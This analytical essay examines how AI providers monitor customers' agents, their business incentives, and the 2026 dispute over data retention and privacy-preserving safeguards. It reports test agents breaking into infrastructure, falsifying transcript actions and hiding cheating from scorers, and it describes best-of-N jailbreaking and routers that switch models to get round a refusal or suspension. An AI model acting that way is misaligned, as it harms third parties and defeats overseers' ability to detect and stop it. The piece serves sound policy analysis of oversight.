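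Anthropic took about a day to find six bad runs among 141,006. The information had been in the logs since April, but nobody looked for it until three months later. Without the logs, the two organisations might never have learned that they had a problem to fix. Hugging Face also relied on its own logs. After commercial models refused to help, it switched to an open-weight model and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, when such work usually takes days.

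Anthropic would have had more trouble investigating a customer's agent. It usually keeps customers' logs for at most 30 days, so by late July it would have deleted the records from April unless it had flagged them at the time. For a customer with zero data retention, it would have had no stored records to search.

An agent may also tamper with the record. The agents in OpenAI's test wanted to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different copies of the record. The agents did not alter their written reasoning and discussed the deception openly in it, which made the deception easier to reconstruct,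 but a more careful agent might not leave such evidence.

### Do tests with the safeguards off count?

OpenAI and Anthropic both reply that these incidents are weak evidence of how well they protect the public from customers' agents. They had turned off or reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI first accepted responsibility, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that the company had intentionally reduced its safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

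OpenAI has run its "auto-review" system on records of the attack. In this system, a second model examines an agent's riskier actions before they happen. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In another experiment, giving agents the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products made them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI also found that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A monitor of this kind already existed in July, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests.

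I find much of this reply convincing, or would if the evidence stopped there.

 

In these tests, no customer had asked OpenAI or Anthropic not to monitor, and no contract or business model set the level of monitoring, so the incidents are poor evidence that commerce weakens oversight. The espionage case also gives the reply some support, because Anthropic was monitoring live traffic and noticed the attackers itself. But the spies, and the criminals with the stolen key, were using Anthropic's commercial service, and they still had time to break into other organisations.

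OpenAI's experiments are also limited because it ran them after the fact, on an attack it had already studied. For its wider review of past records, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the monitor in the experiments was improved in the same way, it would probably do less well against a new kind of attack.

Some of the protection also comes from OpenAI's own products rather than the model. A customer who connects through the API can write its own instructions and use its own harness, so it may not get the hundredfold improvement. OpenAI recommends that customers use auto-review, a mode in its coding agent, Codex. Agents also misbehave outside tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the 44 incidents METR has documented include agents that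 acted against their users' intentions.

The reply is weakest on what happened after the alerts. Better safeguards would have given OpenAI's staff another warning, but they had a warning on 27 June and let the test continue. Forlini (2026) argued in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI was unaware of what its agents were doing, that cast doubt on its ability to monitor them responsibly. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule is fairly easy to follow in a company's own tests, where a false alarm takes up some research time. If a provider applied it to customers' agents, each false alarm would interrupt a paying customer's work.

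## Do providers profit from keeping the weights and watching their use?

Anthropic and OpenAI have a strong financial reason to keep the weights of their best models private. They have weaker financial reasons to read customers' traffic, and some customers pay them to read less.

### How providers charge for access

inter.capital, an investment website, describes three ways in which Anthropic sells access. Developers and businesses pay for each token through the API, with no minimum. Larger customers can reserve capacity, paying a fixed rate for a guaranteed amount of processing. Individuals can buy a monthly subscription, at $20 for Claude Pro or between $100 and $200 for Claude Max.

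An agent that runs all night brings the provider more money if the agent's owner pays by the token. If the owner has reserved capacity, the agent uses capacity the owner has already bought. If the owner has a subscription, the agent raises the provider's costs without adding revenue.

The provider needs to count or cap tokens whichever way it charges, which is easy when every request passes through servers that it or a cloud partner controls. A provider that handed over the weights could still charge a licence fee, but it would have to trust customers to report their own usage.

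### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed public figures on this business come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add third-quarter figures.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. About 80% came from businesses paying by use, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, which leaves a gross margin of about 85%, the same figure as in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

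Gross margin excludes the cost of developing the next model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so serving customers can account for at most a little over a quarter of that total. Salaries and other expenses are additional.

The table compares revenue with the operating result, which does include those costs. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from a draft of the filing that Reuters saw, as *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports. OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus. Its figures come from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises them. The 2026 figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss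 on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Loss of $20.9 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of $8.1 billion |
| Anthropic, January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
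| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic has made an operating profit in one of the last three quarters. It attributes the latest loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the charges for donations and stock-based pay, its margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

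Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. When a customer spends a dollar on tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The difference matters a lot for Anthropic because marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its first-half revenue, according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic can therefore profit from its weights without having custody of every running copy, but it needs whoever has custody to keep the weights private and count the tokens.

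### Why publishing the weights would cost so much

Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar it charged them. If it had published the weights of all its models at the start of 2026, a hosting company with similar running costs could have charged 20 cents for tokens that Anthropic sold for a dollar and still made money, because it would have had no training costs to recover. Anthropic would have had to lower its price to near 20 cents.

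If Anthropic had charged 20 cents for every dollar it actually charged, its first-half revenue would have been about $3.3 billion, well short of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing. Lower prices would have attracted more use, but with a margin of 5 cents on use that had sold for a dollar, Anthropic would have needed roughly eight times as much use to cover its computing bill. Customers would also have had to bring all of that extra work to Anthropic rather than to a cheaper host.

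This calculation is rough because Anthropic's costs are averages over many models, a rival might run the models less efficiently, and some customers would pay extra for support from the developer. Still, only very large errors would change the conclusion.

Profit gives a provider a stronger reason to keep its latest model's weights private than to keep an older model's private. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A developer therefore loses fewer direct sales by publishing a year-old model, although the free model might still draw customers away from its newer ones. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b while keeping its best models private.

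### Why customers share servers

Customers also save money by sharing a machine. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights, or a large part of them, from its memory. When the chip is working on one request, this reading takes most of the time. If the server instead processes many requests together, which is called batching, it can read the weights once and produce a token for each request.

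Here is an example with invented numbers. A server costs $40 an hour and produces 50 tokens a second for a single user:

- one request at a time: 180,000 tokens an hour, or about $222 per million
- 100 requests together, each slowed to 40 tokens a second: 14.4 million tokens an hour, or about $2.80 per million

Each user waits a little longer, and the cost falls by a factor of 80. The savings stop growing once the chips are calculating as fast as they can or run out of memory for the text of each conversation. Agents reach the memory limit sooner than chatbots because their transcripts are longer.

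Batching saves the most money when requests arrive steadily, and a provider with customers in every time zone is more likely to have a steady flow than a single firm is. That explains why most customers would rather rent a model than run one. But a company that hosts open-weight models gets the same saving, so batching gives customers a reason to rent from the developer in particular only if the developer is the only seller.

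### Agents on a flat monthly fee

A subscription is profitable for the provider if light users' fees cover the cost of heavy users, and there is a limit to how much a person typing questions can use in a day. An agent can run without breaks, and each of its steps costs more than the last because the harness resends the transcript, which keeps getting longer.

Suppose an agent adds 4,000 tokens to its transcript at each step, 3,100 of them written by the model and the rest returned by tools. After thirty steps, it has sent 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 1.86 million tokens of input and received 93,000 tokens of output. A task twice as long would need nearly four times as much input. Someone who runs 54 thirty-step tasks a month, two or three each working day, uses about 100 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens.

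At launch, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. Through the API, that month's work would cost:

- input: 100 × $10 = $1,000
- output: 5 × $50 = $250
- total: $1,250

On the most expensive Max plan, the subscriber would pay $200.

Most of the input is text that the model has already processed. Providers charge less for this text when their servers can reuse the earlier computation, which they call caching. If 90% of the input qualified and cost a tenth of the usual price, the input would cost $190 and the total would be $440. That is still more than twice the price of the plan, even without any initial charge for storing the text.

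The provider doesn't necessarily lose cash on this subscriber. If serving the tasks costs 15% of their API price, it would spend about $66 on the cached version and $188 on the uncached one, which is just under the price of the plan. Its more certain loss is the API sale it could have made. When it is short of chips, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, it may also have to rent expensive capacity to keep the agent running. These figures are for a modest 54 tasks, and someone running several agents around the clock could easily use ten times as much.

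Anthropic first responded in July 2025 by announcing weekly usage limits for subscribers, in addition to limits that reset every few hours. In April 2026 it stopped subscribers from using their plan's allowance in other companies' harnesses, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw, and told them to pay by use instead. The next month it announced plans for a separate monthly credit to cover agents of this kind. Anthropic announced these three changes in under a year, so flat pricing for other companies' agents is too unstable to build a business on.

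A provider has an engineering reason to prefer its own harness, because it can design it to keep the start of each request unchanged so that caching works. Anthropic also wrote most of the tools in Claude Code, so it has a much better idea of what a tool call does there than it would with a customer's own "nightly cleanup" tool. A rule that requires subscribers to use the provider's harness, though meant to protect revenue, can therefore make agents easier to watch, at least for those subscribers who don't move to another company.

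### Does reading the traffic pay?

To bill a customer, a provider needs to know only which account made each request, which model answered and how many tokens went each way. These records have some value for safety because they can reveal that an account is sending several requests a second or has suddenly become active at night, but they can't show whether it is being used to test software or to break into a ministry's network.

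The best commercial reason for providers to read more of their customers' traffic is to catch distillation. At Fable 5's launch price, a billion tokens of answers would cost $50,000, plus the cost of the questions. That is a small sale for Anthropic, and the buyer could use the answers to train a cheaper competitor.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington attributes the narrowing gap between the two countries' models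 mainly to distillation, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

Even if the official is exaggerating, a provider has good reason to look for distillers. Each of a distiller's questions may be harmless, so the provider has to look for patterns across many requests, such as thousands of prompts built from one template, or a group of accounts that divide a subject between them. Software that a provider buys or builds to protect its profits in this way could also serve safety, because much the same software could link the accounts of a spy who splits up an attack.

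The overlap is only partial, because the provider could tune the system to catch competitors and largely ignore an agent that harms a stranger. Fraud and stolen keys give it another reason to monitor, since a customer may refuse to pay for tokens that a thief used. But it can detect much of this from payment details, locations and sudden changes in volume, without reading the text. A provider might also read traffic to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit. That motive is real but hard to measure, and not reading traffic also makes a provider less likely to uncover a scandal.

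Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) explains that the company already uses monitoring both for safety and to enforce its commercial terms.

Enforcement can also cost a provider revenue. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement might slow its growth, though it does not expect to lose all of this business. It did not break down the revenue from these customers, so outsiders can't tell how much came from distillers, customers in forbidden countries or people doing harm.

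I would not read this as evidence that Anthropic tolerates rule-breakers for the money.

 

The company found these customers and disclosed the sum. But every improvement in detection will reveal more paying customers to remove, and a provider that doesn't look can keep their money without knowing that it should remove them.

How much a ban costs a provider depends on how busy its servers are. When Anthropic is renting extra chips at high prices, it can give a banned customer's capacity to someone else and lose very little. That may change, because Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and owes much of it regardless of demand. If capacity grows faster than demand, idle chips will cost nearly as much as busy ones, and Anthropic will lose almost the full price of the tokens each banned customer would have bought.

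Customers who care about privacy give providers another reason to monitor use less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's data-retention issues among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI. The effect of the data-retention issues alone therefore can't be determined from the slowdown.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. This structure gives Anthropic legal room to pay for monitoring that loses money, but doesn't require it to. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. An argument that relies on this structure also differs from the original one, which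 was that commerce would preserve the safeguard without anyone having to make a sacrifice.

### What holds a customer to one provider

A provider can insist on monitoring if its customers would find it hard to leave. Analysts disagree about how hard leaving is. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers will stay. According to the report, a lead on benchmarks loses half its value within 6 to 12 months, but Claude Code is deeply embedded in customers' compliance procedures and in the automated pipelines that test and release their software, and swapping the model does not undo that integration.

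A firm that builds an agent around one model adjusts the agent's instructions to suit that model and tests the results. If the firm changes models, it has to repeat the tests, and its security staff may have to approve a new supplier. For a firm with hundreds of agents, that could take months.

Anthropic's accounts give this view some support. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers now spend at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. These figures show that customers like the product, but not whether they would stay if they liked it less, because most have been spending at this level for only a few months.

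The contracts suggest a weaker hold on customers. Kahn reports that many can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum over several years. In June 2026 its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic earned in that quarter. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, so a few buyers may have had a lot of bargaining power.

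Customers have also changed models quickly. Most of those who moved to Anthropic's newest models were already using Anthropic's API, which made the change much easier than moving to a competitor. But their speed suggests that retesting an agent is a smaller obstacle than PitchBook's argument implies.

Price gives customers a reason to consider other models. Anthropic warns in its filing that it might have to lower token prices. Price cuts and discounts had already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of the third-quarter total. Lorica expects prices to keep falling as open-weight models improve. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". This is one executive's opinion, and most of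 Anthropic's customers were increasing their spending at the time.

Routing software makes it easier to act on such opinions. A router sits between the harness and the providers. It accepts requests in one format, translates them for whichever model the customer has chosen, and translates the answers back. The customer can set rules, such as sending difficult planning to Fable and routine edits to an open-weight model. If 70% of a firm's spending goes on work that a model at a tenth of the price can do, routing that work to the cheaper model cuts the bill by 63%. The firm can stay with its original provider and pay it less each month.

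Routers save less on agents than this calculation suggests, because a new model has to read the whole transcript from the beginning. At $10 per million tokens, reading 100,000 tokens costs $1 at full price and 10 cents from a cache, so changing models at every step could lose much of the savings. It usually makes more sense to choose a model for a whole task, or for a separate part of one.

Routers also affect a provider's ability to watch and stop an agent. If the router belongs to a company such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, the provider may know only that company as its customer unless the company passes on an identifier for each user. The routing company sees more of what the agent does than the provider does, and it can close the user's account. If the user runs the router on their own machines, no outsider sees that much of the agent's activity.

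Many routers can also try a second model when the first one fails. Customers want this to keep an agent working during an outage, for example, but they can also have the router switch models after a refusal or a suspension. A provider's block would then delay the agent only for the time it takes to send the request to another provider.

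## What happened when a provider refused customers zero data retention?

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers with zero data retention to let it store their prompts and answers for 30 days if they wanted to use its best models. These customers could instead move to a competitor or stay on an older Claude model, so the episode is the closest thing so far to a market test of monitoring. Anthropic made no general exception for twelve weeks. It then let eligible customers use the new models without storage, and about twelve weeks later it released a system in which software still compares their requests over time but Anthropic's staff can't read them.

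### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied on every platform that offered them. It also covers any later model that Anthropic designates a "Covered Model", meaning one that is much more capable than earlier models and more dangerous if misused. People on consumer plans noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

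Anthropic did not change its zero data retention (ZDR) terms for older models. A firm using Anthropic's own API could turn on storage in one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest. On Microsoft's cloud, a firm with ZDR had to create a separate subscription.

Anthropic wanted the text because some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example in its June policy is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

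This example is a fairly weak argument for storing text, because Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers even under ordinary ZDR terms and could already have noticed an account with hundreds of blocked requests. Anthropic's other examples, espionage and extortion campaigns, are better, because attackers who split up their work may leave no blocked requests to count.

Anthropic knew that it might pay for the rule. Its own risk report warned that it could lose business if competitors did not follow.

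When the rule launched, customers also received conflicting information about where their data would go. Anthropic's policy told Bedrock customers that their stored data would stay in their AWS environment. AWS told them that it would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", which was consistent with the setting they had to accept. A compliance officer who read both pages in June had good reason to withhold approval until someone explained the discrepancy.

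### What customers objected to

Many firms had already promised their customers that only certain suppliers would hold the customers' data. Anthropic later acknowledged that adding a supplier is a lot of work, since a firm may have to notify every customer and update its contracts. A payroll company with 5,000 clients, for instance, might have to send 5,000 notices before its programmers could use Fable 5 on client records.

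The possibility that Anthropic's staff would read the text caused a separate problem, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. Anthropic's limits on its reviewers don't help a law firm that isn't allowed to show a document to any outsider.

Bedrock customers had a more specific complaint. According to InfoQ, Bedrock had passed procurement, legal review and security questionnaires because it guaranteed that model developers never saw customers' data. Securosis complained that AWS had gone from a neutral broker to "a passthrough". It held Anthropic responsible but accepted that the safety reason might be genuine.

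CX Today reports that banks, healthcare providers and legal firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and other privacy rules. This probably overstates the law, because the regulation lets suppliers store personal data for a lawful purpose under a suitable contract. But a bank's lawyers can take months to decide whether a contract is suitable, and the bank can't use the model in the meantime.

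Few of these objections were to monitoring itself. According to Anthropic, large firms already monitored their employees for signs of insider wrongdoing and wanted help doing the same for agents. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing its customers this way, but the customers later endorsed a design that keeps the automated monitoring and removes Anthropic's storage and reviewers, as one would expect if the account is roughly right.

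They were also in a strong position to ask for it. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, what data the software could access, and when a person could look at it.

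### OpenAI promises to keep ZDR

On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its frontier models, and previewed Private Safety Processing as a way to do so safely. It said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, but Axios contrasted the two companies in the headline of *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

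OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the underlying problem. Its announcement adds the example of an agent that keeps acting after the user tells it to stop, which software can recognise only if it has access to both the instruction and the agent's later actions.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He also pointed out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some information. A customer with "zero" retention under OpenAI's scheme therefore still has its conversations stored somewhere, though OpenAI promises that its staff can't read them.

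OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as apparent child sexual abuse material and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires the company to report such material.

OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout in September, along with a technical white paper. It does not appear to have published the paper or announced a general release by early December. So OpenAI had only a prototype when it used the promise to set itself apart from Anthropic. Most of its privacy-conscious customers could buy only its ordinary ZDR terms, with checks on one interaction at a time.

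### The exemption and the replacement

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's preview. Thirteen days is too short to consult more than 100 companies, so Anthropic almost certainly began designing EFS before OpenAI went public. OpenAI may have influenced when Anthropic announced EFS, and perhaps its decision to offer something before the system was ready.

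In the announcement, Anthropic explained that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data "is not sufficient" to detect the most sophisticated misuse. Yet it also offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready, which meant using that same method for them.

Anthropic limited the exemption's risk in several ways. The exemption covers customers' internal business applications, so a bank can use it for its own analysts but not automatically for an app it offers to the public. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend the exemption to their business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic names only the Fable models in the offer, although some headlines mentioned Mythos too. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply, and it can withdraw the exemption. These limits do little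 to stop a thief who steals a bank's credentials, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting the logs.

Bedrock customers without an exemption also got different terms. AWS introduced a setting for Fable 5.1 under which it keeps prompts and answers within its own boundary for up to 30 days and Amazon staff do any human review, so Anthropic no longer has to receive the text. This might satisfy a customer that had objected to Anthropic in particular, but it did not help one that could not show its documents to any outsider.

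On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and extended both the 30-day rule and the exemption to it. Two weeks later EFS entered public beta (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It was available through Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's Foundry to follow.

So by early December a customer that had always insisted on ZDR could be using Claude on any of several terms:

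| Terms | Who stores the text | What software can compare over time | Can provider staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR on older models | Nobody, with narrow exceptions | Classifier results only | Not normally |
| Default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | The full text | Yes, if software flags it |
| Temporary ZDR on Fable | Nobody, with narrow exceptions | Classifier results at most | Not normally |
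| EFS beta | The customer | The full text | No |

On AWS, the temporary terms run until 31 December 2026.

The default terms have become slightly looser for everyone else. In June, Anthropic's reviewers could open a conversation that software had flagged for "potential serious harm", and Anthropic would keep text beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later version of the policy, refers only to "potential harm" and lets Anthropic keep text longer once an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic may have meant only to tidy the wording, but taken literally, the new terms leave customers without a large bank's bargaining power slightly more exposed to human review than they were in June.

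### How the two designs compare

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage in an option under development | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What software analyses | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic, across sessions and accounts |
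| What the provider learns | Category and severity of the alert | Anthropic's announcement mentions no signal to Anthropic |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer | Customer |
| Who can suspend access | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on its own platform |
| Status in early December 2026 | Preview; no general release announced | Public beta |

Anthropic calls an alert under EFS a Safety Case. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that it contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load it into its existing alert-tracking software, then look up the conversations in the customer's own storage. The system looks for deliberate misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

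Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns customers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff", meaning they have to handle these alerts themselves. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. A large bank already has a security team that works around the clock, but a regional hospital may not. An alert raised there on a Saturday could go unopened until Monday, too late to stop what an agent did over the weekend.

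OpenAI can suspend an account because of a pattern across sessions, but its staff can't read the conversations to check whether the software made a mistake. The customer can read them and may choose to share some of the text in an appeal, which an honest customer will usually have good reason to do. This works less well for an honest customer whose work is secret, such as a defence contractor, which may have to choose between losing access and disclosing the text it bought ZDR to protect.

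Anthropic has said that EFS alerts go to the customer. One participant in the design praised EFS for letting customers control what happens after an alert. Anthropic can still ban the customer's account if its real-time checks find something, but it has not made clear whether it would ever learn of a pattern that appears only across sessions.

#### Who runs the software?

Wells Fargo said that it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". But on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, according to Pogorelec, the cloud company operates the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment. Anthropic wrote the policy and helped design the system, but it must rely on Amazon and Google to run it there. Both companies sell their own models and earn money from the storage and computing that Claude customers use, so they have little commercial reason to run the system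 especially well, though no obvious reason to run it badly.

Customers' encryption keys offer only limited protection, because the software has to decrypt text before analysing it. The key lets the customer cut off access later and stops a provider's employee from simply opening a file, but the customer still has to trust that the software uses the decrypted text only to look for misuse.

OpenAI is working on ways to prove this to customers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing, in which the processor shields a running program's memory even from whoever operates the machine. The talk also covers remote attestation, in which the machine supplies cryptographic evidence of exactly which program it is running. A customer could then release its key only to a program that the customer or an auditor it trusted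 had inspected.

Tetali lists software updates as one of the unsolved problems. A provider has to update its detection software when attackers change their methods, perhaps overnight. Each update is a new program, which the customer would need to inspect before releasing the key. If the customer takes two weeks to inspect it, the provider's software runs two weeks behind the attackers. A customer could approve every update automatically, but then the attestation would prove only that the provider is running its latest software, which the customer has not inspected.

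### What the provider gave up

For customers on EFS, Anthropic gave up its copy of the text and its reviewers' access to it. It kept automated analysis and the power to revoke customers' access, and either kept custody of the models or left it with the cloud company. This is a good exchange if the customer is the likely victim, since the customer's staff can best judge what looks out of place.

EFS works less well when the victim is someone other than the customer. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic notified the organisations that the attackers had targeted. But if a customer's agent breaks into another company while trying to finish an ordinary task under EFS, the customer's security team gets the alert and holds the conversation. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversation to identify the victim, and the customer's lawyers may delay telling anyone. OpenAI would know the alert's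 category and severity, which might be enough to justify a suspension, but it wouldn't know the victim's name.

Another weakness is that the evidence may be stored in the same cloud account that the intruder has broken into. An intruder with full control of the customer's cloud systems, which criminals linked to ShinyHunters have gained elsewhere, could use the customer's access to Claude and then try to delete the stored conversations or alerts. The customer can guard against this by keeping the logs in a separate account that its ordinary administrators can't alter, but it has to set that up itself. Logs held by Anthropic would have been out of the intruder's reach without the customer having to do anything.

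Anthropic also agreed not to train its classifiers on this text. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's staff can study how such an attack worked and improve their detection if they find it in logs Anthropic holds, but if it takes place inside a customer's EFS storage, they will learn the details only if the customer shares them. This loss of information will grow if the customers with the most valuable systems are the ones that choose EFS.

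### Did Anthropic lose sales?

Some customers stayed away from Fable 5. CX Today describes regulated firms as unable to adopt it, and The Stack, a technology news site, refers to enterprise customers "put off" by the policy, but neither gives a number. The policy covered only the Fable and Mythos models, so a bank that refused Fable 5 could still use an Opus model under its old ZDR terms. Anthropic would then have kept the customer and lost only the difference in revenue between the two models.

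Anthropic's accounts show that revenue growth slowed at about the time the rule was in force without the exemption, which was the last three weeks of the second quarter of 2026 and the first two months of the third. Revenue rose by 147% from the first quarter to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third.

But other events in those months could also have affected sales. Days after the launch, a US export order led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone, which would have hurt sales under any retention policy. Anthropic also faced strong competition from OpenAI, blocked many harmless biology questions and cut its prices. If the retention rule had cost Anthropic 3% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $510 million, the loss would be smaller than the roughly $600 million effect of the price cuts, and outsiders would be unable to isolate it.

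The recovery will also be hard to measure. According to CX Today, Anthropic presented its September changes as a response to complaints about "price, data retention, and safeguards". If regulated firms bought more Claude that autumn, the reason may have been lower prices or fewer refused requests rather than the change to data retention.

Anthropic's decision is more informative than the sales figures because the company was short of chips. Losing customers over a safety rule would have cost it less revenue then than at almost any other time, yet it still gave way. However, it was eight weeks from filing to sell shares to the public, so it had an unusual reason to avoid a quarrel with the country's largest banks.

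### Did competition weaken monitoring or make it last?

The events of the autumn are the strongest case for calling this erosion. Anthropic thought its models were too capable to offer without stored logs, then offered them that way to some of its largest customers for at least twelve weeks. During that time it released a more capable model and extended the exemption to it. Nobody had shown that the risk was lower than Anthropic thought in June, but customers had objected and a competitor was advertising that it would not require stored logs.

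A bank that adopts EFS has its agents under more surveillance than a bank with ZDR did in May 2026, though less of that surveillance reaches Anthropic than under the June rule. In May, classifiers checked each request live, and Anthropic kept their results. Under EFS, software compares the agents' full conversations across sessions and accounts. Provider staff could not normally read the bank's text in May, and they still can't.

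EFS may also bring monitoring to work that had none because frontier models weren't allowed to be used for it. One firm that advised on the design says the safeguards let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it couldn't before, though this is weaker evidence because it comes from a testimonial in Anthropic's own announcement. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik says more cautiously in CBINEWS that privacy-preserving safety systems may make it easier for banks and healthcare providers to adopt AI, depending on the details and on what regulators decide.

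Monitoring that customers helped design is probably more likely to survive competition than the June rule was. A bank that has built EFS alerts into its security procedures benefits from them, for example through early warning of a stolen key, and would lose that benefit by switching to a rival that offers no monitoring. The June rule gave the bank much less in return for its data. OpenAI's decision to build a similar system also helps, because a provider that monitors loses fewer customers when its main competitor does too.

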